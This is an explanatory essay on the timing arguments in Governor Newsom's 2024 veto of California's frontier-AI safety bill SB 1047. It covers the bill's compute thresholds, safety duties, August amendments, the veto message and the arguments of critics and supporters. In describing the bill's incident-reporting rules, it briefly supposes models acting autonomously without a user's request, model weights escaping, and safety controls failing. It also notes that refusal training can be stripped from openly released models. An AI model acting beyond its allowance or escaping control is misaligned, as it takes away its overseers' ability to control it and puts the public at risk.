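# Timing arguments in the veto of California's SB 1047

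## What would SB 1047 have required, and from what date?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed binding safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it, and both houses of the Legislature passed it by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, saying among other things that regulation should be based on evidence of where AI systems were heading. People have argued since then over whether 2024 was too early for such a law.

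A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term has no fixed legal meaning, and each statute sets its own test. Developers train these models by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations to adjust their internal parameters (weights). One such operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computation the training took. SB 1047 used that total and the cost of the computation to determine which models it would have covered.

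Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and three other senators signed on as coauthors. The outside groups that sponsored and promoted it were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. According to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day. On the day of the Assembly vote, Ghaffary (2024) reported a count of 41 to 9, but the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) confirms 48 to 16. Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gave the final Senate vote as 29 to 9.

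### Which models, and which harms

The final text, the California Legislature's enrolled *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to "covered models". These were models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), where that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The first condition is a compute threshold, a rule that brings a model under a law once its training passes a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Newsom objected to sorting models by size.

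A company could also have created a covered model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. If it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost above $10 million, the result would have been a new covered model, and the company would have taken on a developer's duties for it.

These thresholds were high for 2024. That June, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the bill's hearing, described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". If the committee was right, no model then on the market would have met the thresholds.

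The duties all concerned what the bill called "critical harm". The term covered the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon causing mass casualties. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The same casualty and damage thresholds applied when a model acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. The definition excluded everyday complaints about AI, such as bias or misinformation, unless they reached that scale. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

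### The duties

SB 1047 would have required a developer to adopt a written safety and security protocol before training a covered model. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm, how those tests accounted for later modification of the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and give the attorney general the full version on request. It also needed cybersecurity strong enough to protect the model from sophisticated attackers, including those with the resources of a state.

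The developer would also have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the model's training and stopping every copy under the developer's control. This did not include copies that other people had downloaded. The Assembly committee stressed this point because users of openly released models had feared a compulsory kill switch.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and install appropriate safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

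For most of this, the bill would have held developers to negligence law's standard of reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in their position. It listed four factors for a court to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with other developers would have tied each company's legal exposure partly to its competitors' practices, so the standard would have been softer if the industry as a whole was careless.

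Each year, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor, give that auditor unredacted material, and publish a redacted report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Safety incidents included a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, and the failure of important controls, but only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

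SB 1047 would have protected employees and contractors who took concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. The protection would have covered warnings about models below the threshold, even where the employer had broken no law. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

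The state's existing Government Operations Agency would have kept the rules up to date by writing regulations and guidance, which a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve. The governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members, drawn from the open-source community, the AI industry, and experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. The Assembly speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two each.

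The attorney general would have enforced the bill and could have sued for injunctions, damages and civil penalties. The largest penalties would have applied only if there was actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, they could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations, 30 percent. For a model at the bill's $100 million floor, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

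### The calendar

The enrolled text of SB 1047 sets dates for only some provisions. Under California's ordinary rule, the rest would have taken effect on 1 January 2025 if the bill had been signed in September 2024. The pre-training duties would presumably have applied only to training runs that began after that day.

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol, cybersecurity, shutdown capability | 1 January 2025 (default rule) |
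| Reasonable care, pre-release testing, ban on release at unreasonable risk | 1 January 2025 (default rule) |
| Compliance statements and 72-hour incident reports | 1 January 2025 (default rule) |
| Whistleblower protection; customer checks by computing clusters | 1 January 2025 (default rule) |
| Attorney general's suits for injunctions and damages | 1 January 2025 (default rule) |
| Civil penalties tied to training cost | Violations from 1 January 2026 |
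| Yearly outside audits | 1 January 2026 |
| Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | 1 January 2026 |
| New compute thresholds set by regulation | Due by 1 January 2027, then yearly |
| Binding rules for auditors; guidance on preventing critical harm | Due by 1 January 2027, then yearly |

The bill would have taken effect in stages. During 2025, developers would have had to meet its basic requirements, but the attorney general could not yet have sought the heaviest penalty for violations. Audits would have started in 2026, possibly a full year before the state had binding rules for auditors. Until then, auditors would have had only their profession's best practices to follow.

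The third stage matters most to the argument about timing. On 1 January 2027 the agency's own figure would have replaced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the agency would have had to review that figure every year in light of technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards. If the agency had missed its deadline, the old figure would have stayed in force until it issued a regulation. The agency could not have changed the dollar floors, which would have changed only with inflation or a new statute. Anyone who thought the 2024 threshold premature was therefore objecting to a number that the state would have had to reconsider within about two years.

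### What changed in August 2024

The bill that reached Newsom was milder than the one the Assembly had taken up in June. On 15 August the Assembly's appropriations committee approved it by 11 to 3 with a long list of amendments. The Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) described them as an effort to make the bill more palatable to the technology industry. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the changes. Calvin was counsel to one of the bill's sponsors and had reason to present them favorably, but the enrolled text confirms the main ones.

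The largest cut was the Frontier Model Division, a dedicated state regulator that earlier versions of the bill would have created. The amendments removed it and gave its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency. They also removed the threat of perjury from companies' compliance filings. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, instead of giving "reasonable assurance". This was a lower standard for developers, who cannot foresee everything a model might do. The amendments also dropped requirements to specify tests before training started and to publish uniform prices. They added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which would have shielded smaller firms and researchers who adapt other companies' models.

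Penalties changed too. In the June version the attorney general could seek a civil penalty for any violation. After August, a developer that broke its safety duties without causing harm or an imminent threat could still face an injunction, but no civil penalty. As Calvin noted, California courts grant injunctions only against conduct that threatens irreparable injury. A company that merely wrote a poor protocol would have had little to fear from the state until something went wrong. (Retaliation against whistleblowers kept a separate penalty.)

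Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. Developers had to publish their protocols and audit reports, not just file them with the state, and auditors had to follow binding rules. The board grew from five members to nine. At some point between June and the final text, the start date for outside audits also became earlier. The Assembly committee's version had required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor from 2028, while the enrolled bill required yearly audits from 2026 and dropped the accreditation requirement.

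### Promises already made

The protocol that SB 1047 required was essentially a safety framework with legal force. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for testing a model for severe risks and responding to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one by May 2024, but these were voluntary, and a company could rewrite its own at will. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". When the legislature passed the bill, Wiener said that it "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made.

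Opponents also cited voluntary commitments, but as an argument against a state law. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a business coalition said that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI, as a sign of their support for a national approach. The coalition also called the bill "fundamentally flawed", so its objections were not only about timing. But few of the large developers disputed that someone should test these models for catastrophic risks. They disagreed with Senator Scott Wiener about whether a state should make the commitment to test enforceable now. After the veto, Wiener said in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

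Students of technology policy call this kind of dispute the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, the British scholar who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course easily, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, firms, workers and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended favoring early decisions that are easy to correct.

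SB 1047 followed that advice in part. It would have regulated models that the Legislature's own analysts could not yet identify, and it left the compute thresholds and much of the detail open to yearly revision. But only another act of the Legislature could have changed the core duties, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

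## What did the veto message say about timing?

Newsom (2024) never called the bill premature in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. That word came from others, such as the critics who feared that yearly outside audits would "prematurely calcify" a young field, as Kohler and Klaus (2024) reported in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the veto as a response to the evidence dilemma, in which a government may act wrongly on thin evidence or too late if it waits for better evidence.

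Newsom's veto message was mixed on timing. He called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and described the methods for dealing with catastrophic risk as "rapidly evolving". But he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but did not define that phrase. Strange Loop Canon's blog post *AI bill vetoed, what's next* concluded that Newsom was not worried about regulating too early at all. On that reading, he was worried about regulating what models can do in general and would rather have regulated how people use them.

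The text supports both readings because Newsom objected to both the bill's timing and its design. His objections to timing are reasons to wait and should weaken as the months pass, but his objections to design would apply to the same bill in any year.

| Newsom's objection | Kind | Would another year have cured it? |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of where AI is heading | Timing | Yes, if someone produced the analysis |
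| Safety methods still changing | Timing | Only if the methods settled |
| Federal and state risk studies unfinished | Timing | In part |
| Size decides which models the law covers | Design | No |
| No regard for how people use a system | Design | No |
| False sense of security for the public | Design | No |

### Reasons to wait

The missing trajectory analysis is the clearest timing objection, and it rests on a sensible argument. When the state regulated deepfakes, it could point to harm that had already happened. Nobody wants to wait for the first mass-casualty event, so lawmakers have to rely on evidence of a trend instead. SB 1047 contained little such evidence. In the bill's findings, the Legislature declared only that future AI "may also have the potential" to create new threats, and gave no data on what models could do. A year was long enough to commission a study, since the working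 group that Newsom convened reported in June 2025, about nine months after the veto, though its report may or may not have been the analysis he had asked for.

The two sides disagreed mainly about the order of steps. Newsom wanted the analysis done before the duties were imposed, while SB 1047 would have imposed the duties first and adjusted the compute threshold later.

The objection about changing methods also had substance. *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a podcast recorded after the veto, discussed how hard it was to define the bill's central terms. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill, said it was very hard to know what "reasonable care" meant for models improving so fast. He also thought nobody knew what it meant for a model to "materially enable" a harm. Kevin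 Frazier, a law professor, added that researchers could not yet tell which tests would reveal whether a model was dangerous.

Waiting a year might have narrowed those gaps, but the field was likely to still be changing rapidly in 2025, and a legislature that waits for it to settle could wait for as long as the technology keeps improving. Resolving some of the uncertainty might also have required a law. Ball himself thought that making companies publish their safety plans, as SB 1047 would have done, would help clarify what reasonable care was.

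Newsom also wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Delaying legislation does not achieve this, because a law passed in 2025 will also become outdated unless it can be revised. SB 1047 had several ways to adapt, including yearly revision of the threshold and a requirement that each developer review its safety protocol annually to account for new capabilities and changes in industry practice. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has a weaker mechanism. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether the Legislature should update the law's definitions.

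Newsom named two unfinished studies. One was guidance on national security risks from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. SB 1047 could have taken account of this guidance as it appeared, because the bill would have required developers to consider it and the state's rules for auditors to be consistent with it.

The other study was the state's analysis of the threats that AI posed to critical infrastructure, which California agencies were conducting under a September 2023 executive order. On the day of the veto, Newsom also signed SB 896, which wrote part of that order into law. In *SB 896 Signing Message*, Newsom (2024) explained that the Office of Emergency Services had been working with frontier model companies on risks to the energy system, including those that could cause mass casualties. He directed it to assess water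 systems next and communications after that. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) scheduled the water assessment for "the coming year" and communications shortly afterwards, so a year's delay would probably not have been enough to finish them all. The assessments also did not address the main issue in the veto, because they could show where a power grid is vulnerable but not how quickly AI models are gaining the ability to attack one.

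### Reasons to write a different bill

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove as dangerous or more so. This objection concerns the bill's design rather than its timing. SB 53, enacted a year later, still uses a size test. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and places extra requirements on those with revenue above $500 million a year.

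The same goes for Newsom's objection that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) replied that the bill restricted only the release of unsafe models, not functions. The enrolled text mostly supports him. It placed its safety duties on developers, so a shop that only used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had none. Newsom was right in a narrower sense, because a developer would have owed the same care for a covered model whether its customers used it for trivial or dangerous tasks.

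The veto message's concern about a "false sense of security" came from the bill's size test. If people believed that a law for large models had made AI safe, they might overlook the small ones. Another year could have brought better evidence on how dangerous small models were, but the remedy would still have been to widen the law rather than delay it.

The veto was hard to act on because Newsom objected to both the bill's timing and its design without ranking the two. Wiener could have resubmitted the same bill once the evidence was in if Newsom had objected only to its timing, or introduced a different one right away if the only objection had been to its design. As it was, he could not tell from the message whether SB 1047 would have had any chance if resubmitted in 2025 with a good trajectory analysis.

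### What the message left open

Newsom did not say what an empirical trajectory analysis should contain. He named no measure of capability, forecasting method or time horizon, and he did not say what results would have justified binding duties or counted against them. In its announcement the same day, his office called for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". This added risks to the subject but did not define the method.

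Newsom's office named three people to help develop "workable guardrails" for deploying generative AI: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who codirected Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing and data science at UC Berkeley. They had no authority to declare the evidence sufficient, and in practice that judgment stayed with Newsom, who could also veto the next bill.

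The veto message also set no deadline. Newsom promised to move "thoughtfully — and swiftly" and to keep working with the Legislature during its next session. A veto message only has to explain a refusal, and fixed conditions might have constrained the experts before they started. But without a standard, someone to judge whether it had been met, or a date, the bill's supporters had no way to show that they had met the objection.

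Newsom cited the other AI bills he had signed as examples of evidence-based regulation. His office counted 17 in the previous 30 days, although its list has 18 entries. Most dealt with harms that people had already seen or could easily picture, such as sexually explicit deepfakes, deceptive election material and digital copies of performers made without proper consent. Others required developers to publish information about their training data, or required health plans to consider a patient's circumstances when using AI to review care. Only SB 896 concerned mass-casualty threats, and it ordered a risk analysis but required no precautions from developers. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) carried a statement from OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, saying it looked forward to working with the state on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy.

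### What Newsom had said at Dreamforce

On 17 September 2024, twelve days before the veto, Newsom discussed the bill at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) reported that he wanted regulation to support "risk taking, but not recklessness", and that he feared a chilling effect on the open source community, whose developers release models for anyone to download and modify. He said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. "I can't solve for everything," he added. "What can we solve for?"

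He also spoke about competition. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He thought that signing the wrong bills over several years could badly damage the state's position, but he suggested that people had overstated how much SB 1047 would disrupt the industry overnight.

Only one of these remarks, the contrast between demonstrable and hypothetical risks, is about timing, since research can move a risk from one category to the other. Newsom returned to it in the veto message, where he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks". He gave the worry about California's dominance only a few phrases about protecting innovation. Waiting would not resolve that worry, because if binding duties would drive AI companies away in 2024, a trajectory analysis would not make them stay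 in 2025.

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, concluded that Newsom's written reasons were not his real ones. He pointed out that Newsom had warned of harm to small developers and then vetoed the bill partly because it left small models out. Mowshowitz suspected lobbying, presidential ambition or concern for the industry. He was inferring motive without direct evidence, but Newsom's emphasis did change. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall, but also that he had signed a law on addictive social media feeds over the objections of the industry's trade groups. Days before the veto, Newsom told an interviewer that a decision on a bill like SB 1047 "depends on who the last person on the call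 was", which is hard to reconcile with a decision based on missing data.

### Urgency and caution at once

Senator Scott Wiener responded to the veto within hours. In a statement from his office, he complained that Newsom had called the risks "urgent" while insisting that "we must move with caution", and had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill was not based on empirical evidence "patently absurd".

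Neither pair of claims is logically contradictory. A bill can cover too few models and still be too strict with the ones it covers. In practice, though, extending SB 1047 to smaller models to answer the first complaint would have increased the burden on the open source developers Newsom had said he wanted to protect.

Newsom ruled out waiting for a catastrophe but proposed waiting for an analysis. His urgency and his caution are compatible too, as long as the analysis, and a law based on it, arrive before a catastrophe does. How much time there was depended on whom one believed. Kohler and Klaus quoted a warning from Anthropic that serious misuse of AI might be "as little as 1-3 years" away. A year of study would have used up all of that time at the low end of the range and a third of it at the high end. Newsom gave neither an estimate of his own nor a deadline for the experts, so nobody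 could check whether his two positions were consistent in practice.

Wiener's charge is harder to answer on safety protocols, which Newsom wrote "must be adopted". Written, published protocols were the core of SB 1047. The veto left them voluntary, and Newsom put nothing binding in their place while the experts worked. By late September he had few options, because a California governor can strike individual items only from spending bills and must otherwise accept or reject a bill whole. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's objections earlier, when there was still time to amend the text. On the Lawfare podcast, Ball partly blamed Wiener and the bill's backers, who he said had shown little willingness to change its core provisions until the very end.

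## Was the science of AI safety too young in 2024 for binding rules?

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, praised the veto in terms similar to Newsom's. She said any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data and fit for purpose" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). She had been making that point since early August 2024. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, Meta and several trade groups had made similar arguments.

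Opponents of SB 1047 argued that developers could not know what "reasonable care" required because there were no agreed tests for catastrophic risk. They said this uncertainty would lead developers to spend too much on compliance or stop releasing models, and that the damage would be hard to undo. Supporters of the bill disputed each of these claims.

### Tests that nobody had agreed on

Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August that "the science surrounding AI safety is still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The bill depended on evaluations, tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a person make a weapon. Lofgren called the bill's requirements "premature" and wrote that developers did not yet have standardized evaluations that could confidently determine whether a system could cause a critical harm.

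Meta had made the same complaint in June. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that "there are no existing benchmarks" for the bill's safety testing, in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Industry and governments were still working out which tests to use. In a coalition letter in May, the trade group SIIA (2024) had proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finish its standards first, after which California could consider safety protocols tied to them.

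Lofgren overstated one point when she wrote that the bill required firms to adhere to NIST guidance that did not yet exist. The bill's supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill contained no such requirement and that NIST had released guidance in July. The July guidance was only a draft, but the supporters were right about the requirement. Even Anthropic (2024), an AI developer that in July was withholding its support pending amendments, described the bill as telling companies to "consider" future guidance.

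The supporters also argued that large developers had already promised to run such tests. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies had committed to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic had applied its own framework to two major product launches. Tests did exist in 2024, but each company chose its own, and Lofgren was right on the narrower point that there was no outside standard for judging a passing result.

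She also thought the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored harms that people already suffered, such as discrimination and deepfakes. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the bill's mass-casualty harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet misused a model to cause one. The letter quoted research which concluded that language models cannot learn independently and so pose no existential threat. That finding has little bearing on SB 1047, which was largely about people misusing models, because a model can help someone plan an attack without learning on its own.

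Four professors accepted that the evidence was incomplete but still supported binding rules. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, dated 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote that the "exact nature and timing of these risks remain uncertain" but that the risks were probable enough to make testing necessary. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the methods behind modern AI. Their cosigners were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. The four predicted that removing the bill's basic measures would look even more clearly mistaken "within a year", once more capable models came out.

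The professors added that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not mind being held responsible for them. This argument is weak because a company pays for tests, auditors and lawyers whether or not the danger is real. Anthropic made a better argument in its July letter. It wrote that current systems were mostly not yet capable of catastrophic harm, but that the trend made it very likely they soon would be. Anthropic was in a position to know, although it included no test results that outsiders could check.

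### What would "reasonable care" have meant?

A developer that cannot measure a risk will struggle to prove that it did enough to address it. Ng (2024), founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made this the center of his case in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He imagined a company that releases a model with safeguards it honestly believes are adequate. A few years later, opinion has shifted, and a prosecutor persuades a jury that the safeguards were not "reasonable." Ng noted that leading researchers could not agree on what harms models might enable or how to protect against them, so he did not see how an ordinary team of developers could.

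Ng warned of fines and even jail when the draft bill still included a perjury provision. But that provision was aimed at developers who lied about a model's design or testing, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). It would not have covered an honest mistake about a model's dangers.

Ng's worry about the jury was sounder, but a veto would not remove it. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* pointed out that AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under tort law, which lets injured people sue. His imaginary company could end up in front of a jury with or without SB 1047. The bill would at least have given the court some factors to consider, starting with the developer's own safety protocol. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a newsletter article, argued that a flexible standard like reasonable care is useful because AI safety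 has no bright lines. Under that standard, developers would not have had to guarantee safety or take every conceivable precaution.

Bengio (2024), in the Fortune essay *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, described the requirements as "light and not prescriptive by intention". The bill left each developer to assess its own risks and write its own protocol. The statute would have listed no tests, and a company could have replaced a poor test as soon as it found a better one. This is a good reply to the fear that the bill would freeze immature methods into law.

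It does not fully answer Lofgren, though, because SB 1047 also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have chosen its own tests, but a court might have had to decide whether the results justified the release. In 2024 a judge would have had competing expert opinions and no accepted method for choosing between them.

Other duties in the bill did not depend on measuring anything. The Markup reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told CalMatters he had witnessed a safety violation in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. If his account is right, a company failed to follow its own procedure, and a regulator could recognize that without advanced science.

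Bengio also compared AI with medicines, aircraft and food, where the public does not let companies "grade their own homework". The comparison helps his case less than it seems to, because regulators in those industries can draw on decades of accepted test methods, which AI lacked. SB 1047 also relied heavily on companies' own assessments, as Bengio said in its defense, although it would have added outside audits from 2026.

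### Would developers have held back their models?

Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, wrote that nobody can predict every use of a model, and that liability for misuse would force developers to "pull back and act defensively". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill would have required reasonable safeguards against a short list of extreme harms, not the prediction of every use.

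Both Fortune essays involved people with an interest in the outcome. Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) noted when Newsom chose her to help write new guardrails. Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's essay, according to a note printed beneath it.

Li was most concerned about openly released models, which universities depend on because few can afford to train a large model. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, so SB 1047 would have placed no duties on the researchers who built them. She feared that companies would stop publishing the models that students and scientists study.

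Li and Lofgren both objected to the bill's "kill switch". Li thought developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone else might delete. This was a misreading, since the bill required a shutdown capability only for models under the developer's control. Bengio said the drafters had included that limit so that open-source developers could comply. Lofgren argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system whose developer could turn it off. But businesses already did this when they built on closed models that they paid to access over the internet.

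The stronger objection concerned liability, and Ng (2024) gave the technical reason for it in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but he noted that there was no known way to stop someone from removing that training once the weights are public. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and thought it absurd to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. Part of his essay attacked a "hazardous capability" test that later drafts of the bill dropped, but his point about safeguards does not depend on that test. If any safeguard can be removed after a model is published, reasonable care may mean never publishing a sufficiently dangerous model.

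Anthropic rejected this kind of analogy. In its July letter, it said that a court would rightly excuse a laptop maker whose product helped a terrorist, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent such misuse, but that an AI developer can in principle train a model to avoid destructive behavior. That distinction is fair for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. A model with public weights is much closer to the motor because, as Ng pointed out, users can remove its safeguards.

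Bengio agreed with Li, in effect, that SB 1047 could keep some future models closed, but he considered that acceptable. For open models much more advanced than those of 2024, he wrote, complying with the bill "will not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He thought a democratic process should weigh the risks and benefits of publishing such a model, because otherwise the most reckless company would decide for everyone.

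Lofgren cited Meta as evidence that companies would hold back, because it had recently decided not to release advanced AI systems in Europe over the rules there. Bengio, Hinton and their cosigners had called it "absurd" to expect large companies to withdraw from the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid basic safety testing. Meta's decision weakens that argument, since the European Union's economy is several times the size of California's. But it was one company's decision about some of its products, under rules that differed from SB 1047.

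Wiener recalled that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had wrongly predicted that everyone would leave the state. But a company can usually comply with privacy rules by changing how it handles data. An open-model developer had no known technical fix for the problem Ng described, so it had more reason to withhold a model.

The Markup reported that Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, open models from overseas, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. Nobody can test this prediction because Newsom vetoed the bill. But three of the top six open models in Stoica's preferred ranking were already Chinese in August 2024, so American developers faced that competition before California had imposed any legal duties on them.

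### Which mistakes would have been harder to undo?

A regulator can correct a bad rule, so anyone arguing for waiting must also explain why a correction would come too late. Li and Ng both expected other governments to copy California, which would have spread any mistake in the bill. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo feared that open-source development would move elsewhere and that the bill would cement the dominance of the largest companies (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Anthropic warned in its July letter that overly prescriptive testing rules could lock the industry into "poor practices for the long-term".

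Software developers commonly give their code away with broad waivers of liability. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Dean Ball credited those waivers with much of open source's success. He called SB 1047 a "light attack" on this foundation and questioned whether regulators would stop there. Better safety tests would not have settled his concern, which was about precedent.

Supporters also appealed to irreversibility, but their concern was released models instead of laws. Bengio gave the example of an openly released model that people were using at massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material. Its terms of use forbade this, but the developer could not withdraw the model. With more capable models on the way, he wrote, "we cannot wait for their open release before acting".

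Nobody can recall published model weights, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad law, although it may not recover the research and companies lost in the meantime. This difference favors acting early only if the models are dangerous enough, and determining that requires the kind of evaluation that Lofgren said did not exist.

Lofgren accepted that the risks of open models might one day justify SB 1047's precautions, but said that "current evidence suggests otherwise". She cited a July report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet. She and Bengio disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence was poor. She wanted evidence of danger before the state restricted anyone, while he wanted developers to look for danger before releasing a model they could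 not take back.

As an alternative, Lofgren and Eshoo recommended federal rules on the physical tools and materials that people would need to make weapons with AI's help. These rules would work even if the science of AI were too young to test models reliably. They would do little, though, to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which SB 1047 also covered and which an attacker can carry out with an ordinary computer.

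### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic was unusual in wanting a law while accepting most of the opponents' premise that the science was immature. In its July letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee, the company explained this view from its own experience. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months writing the industry's first safety framework, then found "many ambiguities" when they applied it to a product. Anthropic called such policies "wet clay" and saw a substantial risk that the state would pick the wrong safety practices if it enforced particular ones.

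SB 1047 relied on deterrence. Companies that spent more than $100 million to train a model would have to write and publish a safety protocol, but the state would not dictate its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could mostly punish companies only for dishonesty or for failing to have a protocol and carry it out, except when a catastrophe was imminent. If a protocol fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. This would give developers a financial reason to find out what worked, without requiring the state to know in advance.

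Deterrence depends on a company believing in the danger. Anthropic argued that it had the advantage of letting honest skeptics "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril, but this would have put everyone else at risk too. A lawsuit after a mass-casualty attack can punish a developer but cannot reverse the attack, and the damages could exceed what the company can pay. For this reason, Bengio's camp wanted testing before release.

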